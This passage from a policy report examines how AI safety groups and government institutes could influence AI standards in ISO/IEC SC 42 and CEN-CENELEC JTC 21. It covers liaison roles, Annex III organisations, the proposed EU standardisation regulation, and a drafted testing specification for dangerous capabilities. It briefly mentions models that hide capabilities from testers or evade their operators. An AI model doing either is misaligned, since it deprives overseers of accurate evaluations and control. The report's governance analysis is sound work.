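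The risk depends on what the committee discloses. If it published only the number of experts from each employer, individuals would have little to fear, and the objection about personal data would mostly disappear. Minutes that attributed each remark to a named person would be riskier. An employee who thought her company's preferred test was too easy might keep quiet if her manager could read her remarks. Consultants might also lose some business if they had to name their clients.

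### Would it reduce the sale of standards?

National bodies such as DIN depend on selling standards, so they have an interest in controlling access to the text. A company that could download a nearly final draft for free might not buy the published version. But the public can already get the enquiry draft, often the closest substitute for the finished text, through a national body. Publishing an early working draft would probably reduce sales much less, because a company couldn't safely rely on a text that was still changing.

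The commercial argument is even weaker for other documents, because a list of employers can't replace a standard and minutes rarely contain enough of the text to do so. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model "would have to be assessed" before it introduced rules like those for expert groups. That justifies an assessment but doesn't show that disclosure would cause a loss. The Court has already imposed a duty to disclose cited standards, which threatens sales more directly.

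### Can outsiders judge influence without disclosure?

An outsider can compare the published enquiry draft with the finished standard and see, for example, that a required test has become a recommendation. The texts don't show whether a developer asked for the change or several countries independently found the test impractical.

A list of employers would settle much of the dispute over who makes up JTC 21 and help a chair notice when several national delegates work for the same company. But like the existing counts, it wouldn't measure influence or identify AI safety specialists.

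The comment tables would be more informative, because they show how the group responded to each proposed change. But national comments are listed under a country's name, so a company whose employee had persuaded a mirror committee would still not appear. To trace a change to a company, an outsider would need the tables, the experts' employers and some record of what happened in the national committees. CEN and CENELEC could publish the first two when the Commission cites a standard. By then the experts would already have had the privacy they needed to negotiate a compromise.

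## The formal places given to public-interest groups

Some public-interest groups have a formal place in SC 42 or JTC 21, which lets them read drafts before the committee publishes them. ISO and IEC admit such groups as liaison organisations, and ISO also has a consumer committee, COPOLCO. In Europe, four bodies have extra rights as Annex III organisations. None of these roles includes a vote on standards, so even a group with an expert at every meeting has to persuade the national bodies.

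| Place | Who can hold it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Category A liaison | International or regional non-profit organisations | Follow a whole committee's work, comment on drafts, appoint experts and propose standards |
| Category B liaison | Intergovernmental organisations | Receive reports on the work |
| Category C liaison | Organisations with technical knowledge of a working group's subject | Appoint experts who help to draft in that group |
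| Member of COPOLCO | National bodies, some of which send consumer representatives | Advise ISO's Council and suggest subjects |
| Annex III organisation | European organisations for small firms, consumers, the environment and social interests | Take part in drafting, give an opinion on drafts and receive EU funding |

### Liaison organisations and COPOLCO

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, an applicant for category A has long had to be a non-profit legal entity with members across the world or at least a broad region. An institute that has staff but no members may therefore not qualify. The applicant must also show relevant expertise and a proper process for agreeing on the comments it sends. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the application, so the countries already in SC 42 decide which outside organisations join.

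The committee should treat a liaison organisation's comments like those of a national body, and should seek the organisation's backing for any document that interests it. Suppose Consumers International, one of SC 42's liaisons, objected that a draft standard on chatbots ignored teenage users. The working group would have to answer the comment, and the organisation's expert could argue for it at the next meeting. But if the group still refused to change the draft, the standard could go to a ballot and pass without Consumers International's support.

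Liaison status is also open to groups that promote industry's use of AI. According to ETUC, JTC 21 granted it in 2025 to AIRISE, a group of 14 organisations from 11 countries that promotes the use of AI in manufacturing.

ISO set up COPOLCO in 1978 to advise its Council on consumer policy. COPOLCO doesn't draft standards, but it can influence which ones ISO starts. In 2001 the Council asked it whether ISO could usefully write a standard on corporate social responsibility. COPOLCO said yes the following year, which eventually led to ISO 26000. A COPOLCO report on severe harm from AI might start a similar discussion. But a national body would first have to raise the subject there, and COPOLCO's members might reasonably prefer to work on problems consumers face more often, such as unsafe toys.

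### What EU law gives the Annex III organisations

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires CEN and CENELEC to "encourage and facilitate" participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. This duty applies when a committee considers a new project, discusses the text, collects comments and revises the standard. CEN and CENELEC are supposed to fulfil it mainly through the organisations that the EU funds.

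Annex III of the regulation sets the conditions for that funding. Each organisation must be non-governmental and non-profit, and must exist to represent its interest in European standardisation. It also needs a mandate from national organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states (currently 18 of 27). The consumer, environmental and social organisations must also be independent of commercial interests.

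Besides being consulted on standardisation requests, the four organisations can give a formal opinion on a draft. The opinion may persuade national delegates, but CEN and CENELEC don't count it as a vote, so ETUC's complaint that this right has little force is fair.

In July 2025 the Commission opened another route, outside the committees, by inviting civil society groups, academics and companies to apply for seats on the AI Act's Advisory Forum. The forum, where CEN, CENELEC and ETSI also sit, advises the Commission on standardisation and other subjects. A member could warn the Commission that a draft standard was weak, but a seat on the forum would not let it help rewrite the draft.

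### The record in JTC 21

All four Annex III organisations follow JTC 21, but they do very different amounts of work there, as the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026.

Small Business Standards (SBS) has the strongest formal position. It holds the convenorship of working group 2, which wrote EN 18286 and is also drafting the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. A convenor has to be neutral, but SBS was founded to represent small businesses, so it should be counted as a public-interest voice only with caution. A firm with ten employees may want a risk management standard it can apply in two weeks, while a researcher worried about severe harm may want a difficult test that takes months.

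ANEC, the consumer organisation, has the widest coverage, with experts in all five working groups, so it can notice when a change to one draft weakens another. In April 2025 ANEC held the first meeting of a task force on AI and consumers, which officials from the Commission's AI Office attended.

ETUC takes part in several working groups and leads the Inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023 on the initiative of SBS and ETUC. ETUC has led the group since then, and ANEC has more recently provided a co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active members include SBS, the Commission, some civil society organisations and a few industry representatives. It has produced a newsletter, surveyed members and proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive. This work may bring in more people, but the task group doesn't draft standards, so its members have to argue about their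 content elsewhere.

ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems to monitor the drafts without joining the technical discussions. That may be a sensible use of its time, because energy use isn't among the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards.

The Commission also gave three examples of active groups that aren't Annex III organisations: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, the network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. None of the seven organisations it named works mainly on severe harm from AI.

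These places haven't protected all the projects that public-interest groups care about. In a September 2025 newsletter, ETUC listed several that were relevant to civil society but outside the Commission's request, including guidelines on AI's environmental impact and a report on assessing its effects on fundamental rights. JTC 21 planned to adapt their schedules so that the requested standards came first. ETUC also reported that, for one of the requested standards, the trustworthiness group still expected contributions from civil society on human oversight, transparency and logging.

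### A sentence that changed in Europe and stayed the same elsewhere

Outsiders can rarely tell which sentences in JTC 21's drafts these groups have changed, because the comments are confidential. For example, an early draft of the risk management standard had a catalogue of risks in an annex, and in 2025 the drafters decided to make the catalogue a separate document. Consumer groups may have seen this as a loss, since a company could follow the standard without opening the catalogue, or they may equally have asked for it, since a separate list is easier to update. ETUC reported the decision but did not say who had wanted it.

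Household appliances are a clearer case. Their safety standards long took little account of users who were children or had disabilities, and ANEC campaigned against this for years. Under the 2012 edition of the European standard, EN 60335-1, the instructions normally have to tell owners that children from the age of eight and people with reduced physical, sensory or mental abilities can use the appliance if someone supervises or instructs them. The European standard was adapted from a 2010 international standard, IEC 60335-1, which kept older wording that the appliance is not intended for such people unless someone supervises or instructs them.

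The two sentences look almost the same, but a manufacturer who follows the European one has to allow for ten-year-old users. Other organisations also wanted this, so the credit isn't ANEC's alone. Consumer groups didn't get the same wording into the international text, which many countries outside Europe also voted on.

A similar choice of words could matter a great deal for AI. If a standard for chatbots covers only adults who use the product as intended, a developer has much less to test than if it also covers teenagers and people trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

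### How ISO 26000 sought a balance

ISO tried a very different design for ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, which it published in November 2010. The working group sorted its experts into six categories:

- industry;
- government;
- labour;
- consumers;
- non-governmental organisations;
- service, support, research and others.

Each national body could appoint up to six experts, one from each category, and liaison organisations could normally appoint two. ISO encouraged national bodies to seek the same mix in their mirror committees. A developing country, Brazil, and a rich one, Sweden, led the work together. A fund helped pay for people who couldn't afford to travel. The group also put its working documents on a public website, which neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 does.

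By the end, about 450 experts from 99 countries and 42 liaison organisations were taking part. In the final ballot, 66 national bodies voted in favour and 5 voted against, including those of the United States and India. The six categories changed who discussed the text, but national bodies still decided whether to approve it.

Industry sent far more experts than labour or consumer groups did. Rüdiger Hahn and Christian Weidtmann's *Transnational Governance, Deliberative Democracy, and the Legitimacy of ISO 26000* (2016) found the process fairly legitimate overall but participation uneven. This isn't surprising, because reserving a seat for a trade unionist doesn't fund her time. The last category was also awkward because it grouped university researchers with consultants, so a country could fill the place with someone who hoped to sell advice on the finished standard.

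The unions had few experts, but an agreement that ISO signed in 2005 with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour, greatly strengthened their position. It required the new standard to be consistent with the agency's labour standards. When a company's expert objected to a passage on working conditions, the unions could point to a text that governments had already accepted. People concerned with severe harm from AI have very few such texts to point to. The closest is probably the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary.

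ISO 26000 contains recommendations but no requirements, and its scope rules out certification. ISO's management board had chosen guidance before the working group first met, so the balance of interests in the group did not cause this. The lack of requirements probably made agreement easier, since companies have less reason to contest recommendations they can ignore. ISO 26000 is good evidence that a standards body can bring many kinds of people into one working group, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on a harmonised standard, which has legal effects.

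Even with this design, an AI safety institute would not have had its own category. It would have counted as a non-governmental organisation or a research body and competed with every other charity or consultant in its country for a single place.

At its April 2025 plenary, SC 42 considered a Canadian paper on making participation easier. It then surveyed its members on how they bring in and keep new people. ETUC reported that proposals would follow.

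### The proposed new standardisation regulation

*Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, by KAN, a German commission that follows workplace safety standards, describes the revision of Regulation 1025/2012 as part of a European Product Act. The Act would also update the EU's general framework for product laws and its rules for checking products on the market. The European Commission published its proposal for standardisation on 6 October 2026. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it, so JTC 21 continues to work under the existing regulation.

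The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The present duty is only to encourage and facilitate participation, though the effect of the change would depend largely on what happens to a body that fails to ensure it. "Academia" and "civil society" are broad enough to include AI safety researchers, and a government's AI safety institute is presumably a public authority.

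ANEC and ECOS could gain a good deal from the duty on national bodies, since patchy national participation is one of the Annex III organisations' main complaints. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that national bodies would also have to reduce the cost of taking part for small and medium-sized firms. This might not help a charity, because the EU's usual definition of such firms requires an economic activity, though no particular legal form. A non-profit that sells training might qualify, while one that lives on grants probably wouldn't. Parliament could solve this by adding non-profit organisations to the clause.

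Two other proposed changes could make it harder for public-interest groups to influence standards. The proposal would let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Products could also rely on interim results while a full standard was still being developed, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*. Tests for dangerous capabilities are both urgent and specialised, so the Commission might turn to an organisation that knows more about them than JTC 21 does. This could produce a better test sooner, but ANEC and ETUC, which have spent years learning how JTC 21 works, would have to find places and experts in the new organisation. Companies might also use an interim text to help show that they comply before consumer groups had finished commenting on it.

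Small firms' associations like the proposal's aims but want more from it. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, calls for stronger representation of small firms. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited had already warned in October that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expected open-source organisations to benefit significantly.

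Larger organisations were more cautious before the proposal came out. In *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), the German industry federation BDI wanted to keep the strengths of the existing law and make targeted improvements. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the three EU laws in parallel, in a package of two legal acts. Industry and the standards bodies have less reason than a small charity to want a new system, because they already have the staff and contacts to use the old one.

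### Whether severe AI risk needs its own category

Annex III has no category specifically for severe risk from AI, and it is unclear whether one of the existing organisations could take it on.

There are good reasons to think that ANEC, which represents consumers, and ETUC, which represents workers, could also represent AI safety interests. A person who falls ill from a biological weapon made with an AI model is also a consumer, and quite possibly a worker. ANEC and ETUC have experts who already know JTC 21's drafts and the people who write them. They also have mandates from national organisations across Europe, and AI safety groups would find it very hard to get such mandates in 18 countries. If lawmakers created a category for AI safety, they would also have to explain why children and people with disabilities didn't have one. 5Rights and Equinet have become active in JTC 21 without a category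 of their own.

The difficulty is that ANEC and ETUC have other priorities. ANEC answers to consumer organisations, whose members complain about faulty products, unfair contracts and lost privacy. If its expert has two hours to prepare for a meeting on risk management, she will sensibly spend them on a toy that records children's conversations rather than on a model that hides its capabilities from testers. ETUC's members would similarly expect it to start with software that monitors workers. Neither organisation would be neglecting its job, but severe harm may fall on people who have never bought, used or worked with the product, and no Annex III organisation has the job of starting with their interests.

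A separate category for AI safety would settle the priorities but raise other problems. Consumer groups and unions have members in almost every country, whereas AI safety work is concentrated in a small number of institutes that depend on donors. Some of these institutes also work closely with AI developers, and lawmakers would have to decide how much collaboration was compatible with independence from industry. The law also covers products such as lifts and toys, so a category for AI alone would be rather out of place.

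A category for public safety would be easier to defend. It could cover people put at risk by products they neither buy nor use, whether the danger came from an AI model or a chemical plant. Fire services, scientific societies and associations of accident victims could supply the national mandates. But the organisation would give AI only part of its attention.

Any such category would take years to put an expert in a working group. In the meantime, ANEC or ETUC could take on a specialist in severe AI risk, paid for by an outside foundation and with no other duties. The specialist could start reading the drafts almost at once, without taking the organisation's time away from its members' concerns. The foundation would need to be independent of AI companies, because ANEC and ETUC have to be independent of industry to keep their place.

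## How AI safety groups and institutes can gain standing

An AI safety group can help write AI standards without a legal category of its own. SaferAI is a French non-profit that models the risks of advanced AI, and its standardisation lead, James Gealy, holds important posts in both SC 42 and JTC 21. He previously spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer, testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus.

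### What AI safety participants have obtained

In SC 42, Gealy edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, a specification on benchmarking and red teaming for large language models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Committees use such items to explore a subject before voting on a project, so this one may never become a standard. The AI Standards Hub, a British standards programme, also lists him in its profile *James Gealy* as co-leader of JTC 21's risk management project.

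The European post could have the largest legal effect. The original proposal, which BSI published, says the standard will mirror at least Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* says the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The Commission didn't mention SaferAI when it gave the Ombudsman examples of active civil society groups, so such a list can miss an AI safety participant with considerable responsibility.

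These posts don't show that SaferAI got the wording it wanted. An editor has to write in what the group agrees, and the comments are confidential, so the public record shows that Gealy edits the text but not which sentences are there because of him.

MLCommons says that two published standards on testing AI cite its benchmarks as examples. Developers can follow both standards without running those benchmarks. The consortium is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to applying ISO/IEC 42001, and wants it to show benchmarking throughout a system's life instead of only at the end. MLCommons is only partly an AI safety organisation, as it also measures how fast AI systems run.

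The AI Standards Lab's public record is mainly analysis. Its standards expert, Koen Holtman, helped update *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), an online guide to the European process. He also worked with people from SaferAI, MLCommons and other organisations on *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares company safety policies with risk management standards. Both are useful to standards drafters, but neither reports a change that the Lab obtained in a standard.

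Government AI safety institutes test advanced models and advise on their risks. The proposal for Gealy's specification, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, cites joint tests that a network of these institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, and Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Singapore submitted the proposal and discussed it at the SC 42 plenary it hosted in April 2026, which more than 250 experts attended, according to Indiplomacy (2026). The institutes' methods have therefore reached SC 42, though it isn't clear from the proposal whether their staff helped to write it.

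### What fifty standards experts said

The small number of AI safety participants raises the question of whether the committees are a suitable place for them. Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi put a version of this question to 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They deliberately chose people with different interests, because people who write standards tend to favour writing more of them. One interviewee said that some standards writers see every problem as one for ISO to solve. The experts came from traditional standards bodies, rival organisations such as business consortia, and governments and companies that use standards.

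The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researchers had set topics but could follow up on answers. To keep the subject manageable, they focused on one case, harmful bias in large language models.

Interviewees generally thought ISO, IEC and similar bodies could play some role. They pointed to the bodies' strong reputations with governments and industry, established procedures, members from many countries and record of producing standards that people use. One called AI standardization the most diverse standards process they had joined. But interviewees also described four serious difficulties.

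The first was adoption. Organizations were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, but not most other AI standards. Companies could choose from a confusing number of similar documents by consortia and government institutes, and a certificate for a model that keeps changing might soon lose its value.

Committees also struggle with questions about values, because they expect technical arguments. The US "four-fifths rule" treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. One interviewee said that a system following a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

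One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the standards process. Several experts said that established technology companies had great influence, but that OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi link this to the purpose of the standards. Internet companies had to agree on technical rules for their networks to work together, but a developer can sell a chatbot without agreeing with anyone on how to make it safe.

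Because of this absence, an AI safety group would face less opposition from the companies that would have to run the tests, but those companies could also more easily ignore a standard they hadn't helped to write.

Finally, interviewees thought that procedures lasting 18 to 36 months were too slow for the newest problems. Some said that wider participation had slowed them further, because new members who couldn't attend regularly reopened questions the group had nearly agreed on. An AI safety researcher who joins late should probably read the old minutes before raising a point.

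Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should focus on "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and leave "leading-edge" problems, such as new methods for testing models, to faster organisations. They also recommend that standards bodies partner with consortia and safety institutes that can supply detailed specifications. For instance, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, while MLCommons maintains the benchmark.

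This is sensible advice, but the study's evidence supports it better for bias than for severe harm. Roberts and Ziosi say their case isn't meant to represent all of advanced AI. Countries disagree about what fairness requires, while hardly any government wants a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. Whether a model can give that help is largely a factual question, although people will still disagree about how much risk to accept. Disagreement over values should therefore be a smaller problem for dangerous capabilities, though speed is probably just as big a problem.

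### Comparing the ways in

An AI safety group or institute has at least six ways to influence a standard. The table is based on the rules and the Berlin budget described earlier, and its speed entries are rough estimates.

| Route | Who has to agree | Speed | Main cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert from a national body | The national body | Over a year to learn the work, up to three for a project | About a third of a full-time job | Can draft text and hold office |
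| Liaison organisation | SC 42's members | An application, then the normal project time | An expert's time and an organisation that qualifies | Can comment and appoint experts; category A can propose standards |
| Government institute advising its national body | The two organisations | Weeks, if a draft is open for comment | Staff time | Can change one country's comments and vote |
| Ready-made draft | A proposer, then SC 42's members | Saves part of the drafting time | Months of specialist writing | Gives the committee its starting text |
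| EU request on general-purpose models | The Commission, then CEN and CENELEC | Years | Persuading officials, then drafting | Can lead to a presumption of conformity |
| Consortium's finished specification | The consortium, then the national bodies | Probably the fastest way to a full standard | Writing and testing the whole document | Can turn the whole text into a standard |

A small group's most dependable option is to place an expert in a national delegation. The expert can work on whichever draft turns out to matter, and colleagues may eventually make them an editor. Liaison status suits an organisation with members in many countries, such as MLCommons, which already has it. A single institute would spend time applying for liaison status and get many of the same drafting rights as an expert in a delegation.

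A ready-made draft can give an institute the same advantage that a company gets when a committee starts from its internal policy. Under its "zero drafts" programme, NIST prepares a preliminary text with input from a wide range of people, who don't have to join a committee, and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. Roberts and Ziosi would like standards bodies to use these drafts more. Some of the civil society people they interviewed were sceptical of open consultations like this one, and said that only full participation would give them meaningful influence. They have a point, because once a committee takes over a text, someone still has to be there to object if a delegate proposes deleting an important clause.

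A consortium can avoid much of the drafting stage by submitting a finished document under ISO and IEC's procedure for publicly available specifications. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts get less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the result. The fast-track ballot on Office Open XML is a good reason to take the warning seriously. The procedure could let through a demanding safety test or an easy one written by the companies that have to pass it.

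The European route has the strongest legal effect but depends most on other people's decisions. Pouget and colleagues note that the Commission may request standards for more parts of the AI Act in future. Until it does, an AI safety group can only argue for a request and prepare material for it.

A newer opening is in the United States, where ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society in June to help write a framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It mentions advanced cybersecurity and biological threats among the risks. INCITS, which also mirrors SC 42, is running the work. An American standard could also give regulators and the public something definite to compare with the descriptions that developers publish under California's SB 53. For an AI safety group that can afford INCITS's fee, this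 may be the best current use of an expert, because the project is already about frontier AI risks.

The routes work well together. An institute could write a draft, ask a national body to propose it, and send an expert to defend it. If it had money for only one of these, it should usually choose the expert, who can both write a draft and answer comments on it.

### Fort's three models for government institutes

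Government institutes have choices that charities don't, because they can make agreements with each other. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Kristina Fort, then at Pivotal Research, proposed three ways for the institutes to work together and rated each for responsiveness (how well it keeps up with the technology), legitimacy (how widely people trust it and take part) and technical expertise.

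| Model | Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | Ten countries and the EU, including the US, UK and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China | Both countries, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
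| Globally inclusive | The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The first model would build on a declaration from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its signatories broadly share an outlook, so they could agree quickly and later submit the result to SC 42. Fort expected China and the existing standards bodies to resist, and most institutes would have needed a wider mandate and more staff. The second model would need strong political support in Washington and Beijing, but even a modest standard might build some trust between the two governments.

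Fort considered the third model the easiest to implement because SC 42 already exists. An institute would have to advise its country's national body and perhaps get one of its own experts nominated to a working group. Fort also thought this could keep the national body from relying too much on companies for technical advice.

The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements. One of the examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. It seems a strange choice for the approach she rated lowest on both responsiveness and expertise, because she reports that NIST had listed it among the subjects that still needed basic scientific work. The low expertise rating could change, since safety institutes would bring their own experts if they took the role she suggests.

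The institutes' work looks like a modest mixture of the first and third models. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the American institute, part of NIST, had clear plans to influence international standards. The Japanese institute had compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk framework to show companies how the two matched. The British institute was developing test methods but had left formal standards work to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute.

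The joint tests of late 2024 and early 2025 then gave several institutes some practice using a common method, as in Fort's first model. Singapore's proposal brought that experience into SC 42, as in Fort's third model. But Roberts and Ziosi found that links between standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak, and singled out the institutes' work on model evaluations as something the committees could use. A British researcher with years of experience testing models might therefore have less effect on SC 42 than a company employee with no such experience who attended every meeting.

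An institute could build closer links with its national standards body by assigning one person to read SC 42's drafts and send the body comments before each deadline. Institutes in several countries could also tell each other what they plan to say, just as multinational companies already coordinate what their employees in different countries say. Neither step would require a treaty or a new organisation.

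### Turning a safety demand into a proposal

"Developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities before release" is a reasonable demand, but a committee can't vote on it as it stands. It needs a scope, requirements that an outsider can check, and a reason why existing projects don't cover the subject. An AI safety institute might start with this scope:

> This document specifies requirements for testing general-purpose AI models, before release, for capabilities that could help a person cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. It covers how to choose which capabilities to test, set test conditions, interpret results and keep records. It does not set a capability level above which a developer may not release a model.

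The last sentence is a large concession, but it avoids the hardest argument, which is over what numerical limits to set. In established fields, experts can often set a number. A food standard can limit lead in parts per million, and aviation allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Pouget and colleagues think the experts writing the AI Act's standards are unlikely to find similar numbers, because AI systems are so varied and experience with them is so short. A later edition could add limits once several developers have used the same tests.

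The scope also leaves out loss of control. A test for whether a model would evade its operator is harder to describe than one for whether it gives useful advice on nerve agents. Gealy's preliminary item on the safety of models may be a better place to explore loss of control.

The requirements below draw on Ziosi and colleagues, who compared the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with older risk standards.

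| Draft requirement | What an assessor can check | Where the idea already exists |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shall list the harmful uses it considered and give a reason for each one it did not test | The list and the reasons | Meta describes scenarios in which people misuse a model |
| The developer shall test the model together with tools that users are likely to add | Records of the tools used | Google adds such tools in its evaluations |
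| The developer shall assess the risk before and after applying safeguards | Two sets of results | Microsoft compares the two; ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends it |
| The developer shall decide before testing what it will do after each possible result | A dated plan | Meta links results to releasing a model, withholding it or stopping development |
| A developer that relies on tests of an earlier model shall assess how the differences affect the risk | A written comparison | ISO 14971 requires this for medical devices |

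The last column is useful in negotiation because a company can't easily call a requirement impossible if its own framework, or a competitor's, already contains it. The companies may have changed their frameworks since 2025, so the institute should check the current versions before each meeting.

A developer could comply with the fourth requirement by writing "release the model" beside every possible result. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to explain how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm, and to justify the level at which they act. This would partly close the gap, because even a poor justification would be in writing, where an assessor could question it.

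Before proposing a new document, the institute should try to get these sentences into one that SC 42 is already writing. ISO/IEC 42119-8 is the obvious candidate, since it covers benchmarking and red teaming and has an editor from an AI safety group. But its proposal limits it to systems that take text and produce text, treats safety as one part of quality, and leaves out details such as the minimum number of prompts in a test. SC 42 also has a project on managing the risks of generative AI. A form from BIS, the Indian national body, for such a project covers the sources of risk, the people at risk and guidance on controls. The institute would have to explain what its own document adds to both. Its best answer is probably that neither is meant to specify how a developer tests, before release, whether a model helps with mass-casualty weapons.

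A Technical Specification would be the right type of document. It needs fewer votes than a full standard and suits a method that may soon change.

Singapore and Japan are likely allies, since Singapore proposed 42119-8 and Japan's institute wrote a red-teaming guide. Britain's institute has long experience of such tests and could help if BSI asks for its advice. Tom Lebrun, who worked on the comparison of safety frameworks, was at the Standards Council of Canada, that country's national body. These four countries have reasons to be interested but may not support the proposal, and even with their support it would need a fifth country willing to nominate an expert. MLCommons could submit the proposal itself as a category A liaison. Companies that sell testing might also support it, though they would prefer requirements that create work for them.

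The institute should expect at least three objections from the working group. A developer will probably say that detailed test records could help the people the standard is meant to stop. This concern is fair, and the standard could let developers give full records to an assessor and publish only a summary. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to leave out sensitive details when it publishes results.

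Other delegates may say that test results don't mean much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that can't answer biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The standard should therefore require developers to state what a result does and doesn't establish. If a simple test raises concern, developers could run a more realistic one. Anthropic and Microsoft already use an initial test to decide whether a model needs closer study.

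A country with no developer of advanced models may see little reason to assign an expert to work on them. But its hospitals and power companies will probably buy these models or be affected by them, and comparable test results would help its government judge them. This argument won't persuade every delegation, but abstentions don't count against the proposal.

### Whether the effort is worthwhile

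Even if SC 42 accepted this proposal, the standard might take three years to appear. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), notes that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate quickly goes out of date. A standard that named today's best benchmark would probably be out of date by the time SC 42 published it.

A requirement to test a model with the tools its users will add should last longer, because it still applies when the tools change. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* reports that speakers at an international session on AI standards made a similar distinction between standards for processes and benchmark standards that have to change with the models. Committees can also revise a standard before its normal five-year review. So the slow pace of standards work is a strong argument against writing test questions into a standard, but a much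 weaker one against specifying what developers have to record and explain.

The science of evaluation is also immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can change a model's score a lot, and that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. An AI safety group that asked SC 42 for a safety certificate would therefore be asking for something its own experts don't think evaluations can support.

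But immature methods still benefit from common reporting rules. ITU says that several laboratories run deeper safety evaluations, but their methods rarely work together. If two laboratories test the same model and only one finds a dangerous capability, others need to know whether they used different prompts, tools or safeguards. A standard could require both laboratories to record all three without certifying either test as good enough. The records would also help researchers improve the tests, if the developer shared them.

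A weak standard could do more damage than a slow one. Pouget and colleagues explain that a working group may deal with a dispute by leaving out the controversial material. For example, if delegates couldn't agree on whether developers should test a model without its safeguards, they might delete the requirement. The published standard might still have "dangerous capabilities" in its title, and a company could advertise that it complied. Customers would have little chance of noticing the omission, so the standard would give them false reassurance, as the cigarette test did.

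An AI safety group should worry more about this if the standard wouldn't exist without the group. JTC 21 will write its risk management standard whoever attends, so staying away would only remove a critic. But if the group starts a new standard on dangerous capabilities, it will have created the label that companies use. It should decide in advance which requirements it won't give up. It could also ask for a modest title, such as "Reporting of tests for dangerous capabilities" rather than "Safety of AI models". If the committee removes the essential requirements anyway, the group should ask friendly national bodies to vote against the text, even after years of work on it, though this would be hard for an editor whose career has come to depend on finishing the document.

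There is a good case for having the same experts work instead on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission has already endorsed the code, which deals directly with the risks that the European standards requests leave out. Text added to the code could affect a developer's next model, whereas an SC 42 draft might not affect models until 2029. The Commission describes harmonised standards and its codes as similar practical tools for following the law, so a group that can shape the code has less need to shape a standard.

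However, the code gives no presumption of conformity, and its authority comes from European law, so a Japanese hospital or a Californian regulator may find it easier to refer to an international or American standard. If the Commission later asks for standards on general-purpose models, CEN and CENELEC will look for people who know both the subject and the procedure, and a newcomer may need 18 months to learn the procedure. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that general-purpose models would make it especially hard to write adequate standards for the AI Act, which is a reason to start training people before the request arrives.

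A European institute with only one suitable expert should probably assign her to the code whenever it is open for revision, because changes to it can take effect sooner. Between revisions, she could work on 42119-8 or the preliminary item on model safety, and suggest better wording based on what developers have learned from the code. An American institute has less reason to wait, since the INCITS framework is being written now and covers the same risks.

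For AI safety as a whole, the effort seems worthwhile if it stays small. Two experts would cost about €217,000 over three years at the rate in the Berlin budget, and could follow the most relevant drafts in both committees. Gealy's posts suggest that even one person can gain considerable access to the standards system, though they can't show how much of the text he has improved. Sending twenty researchers would be much harder to justify, because most of them would do more good by developing tests that a committee could one day adopt.
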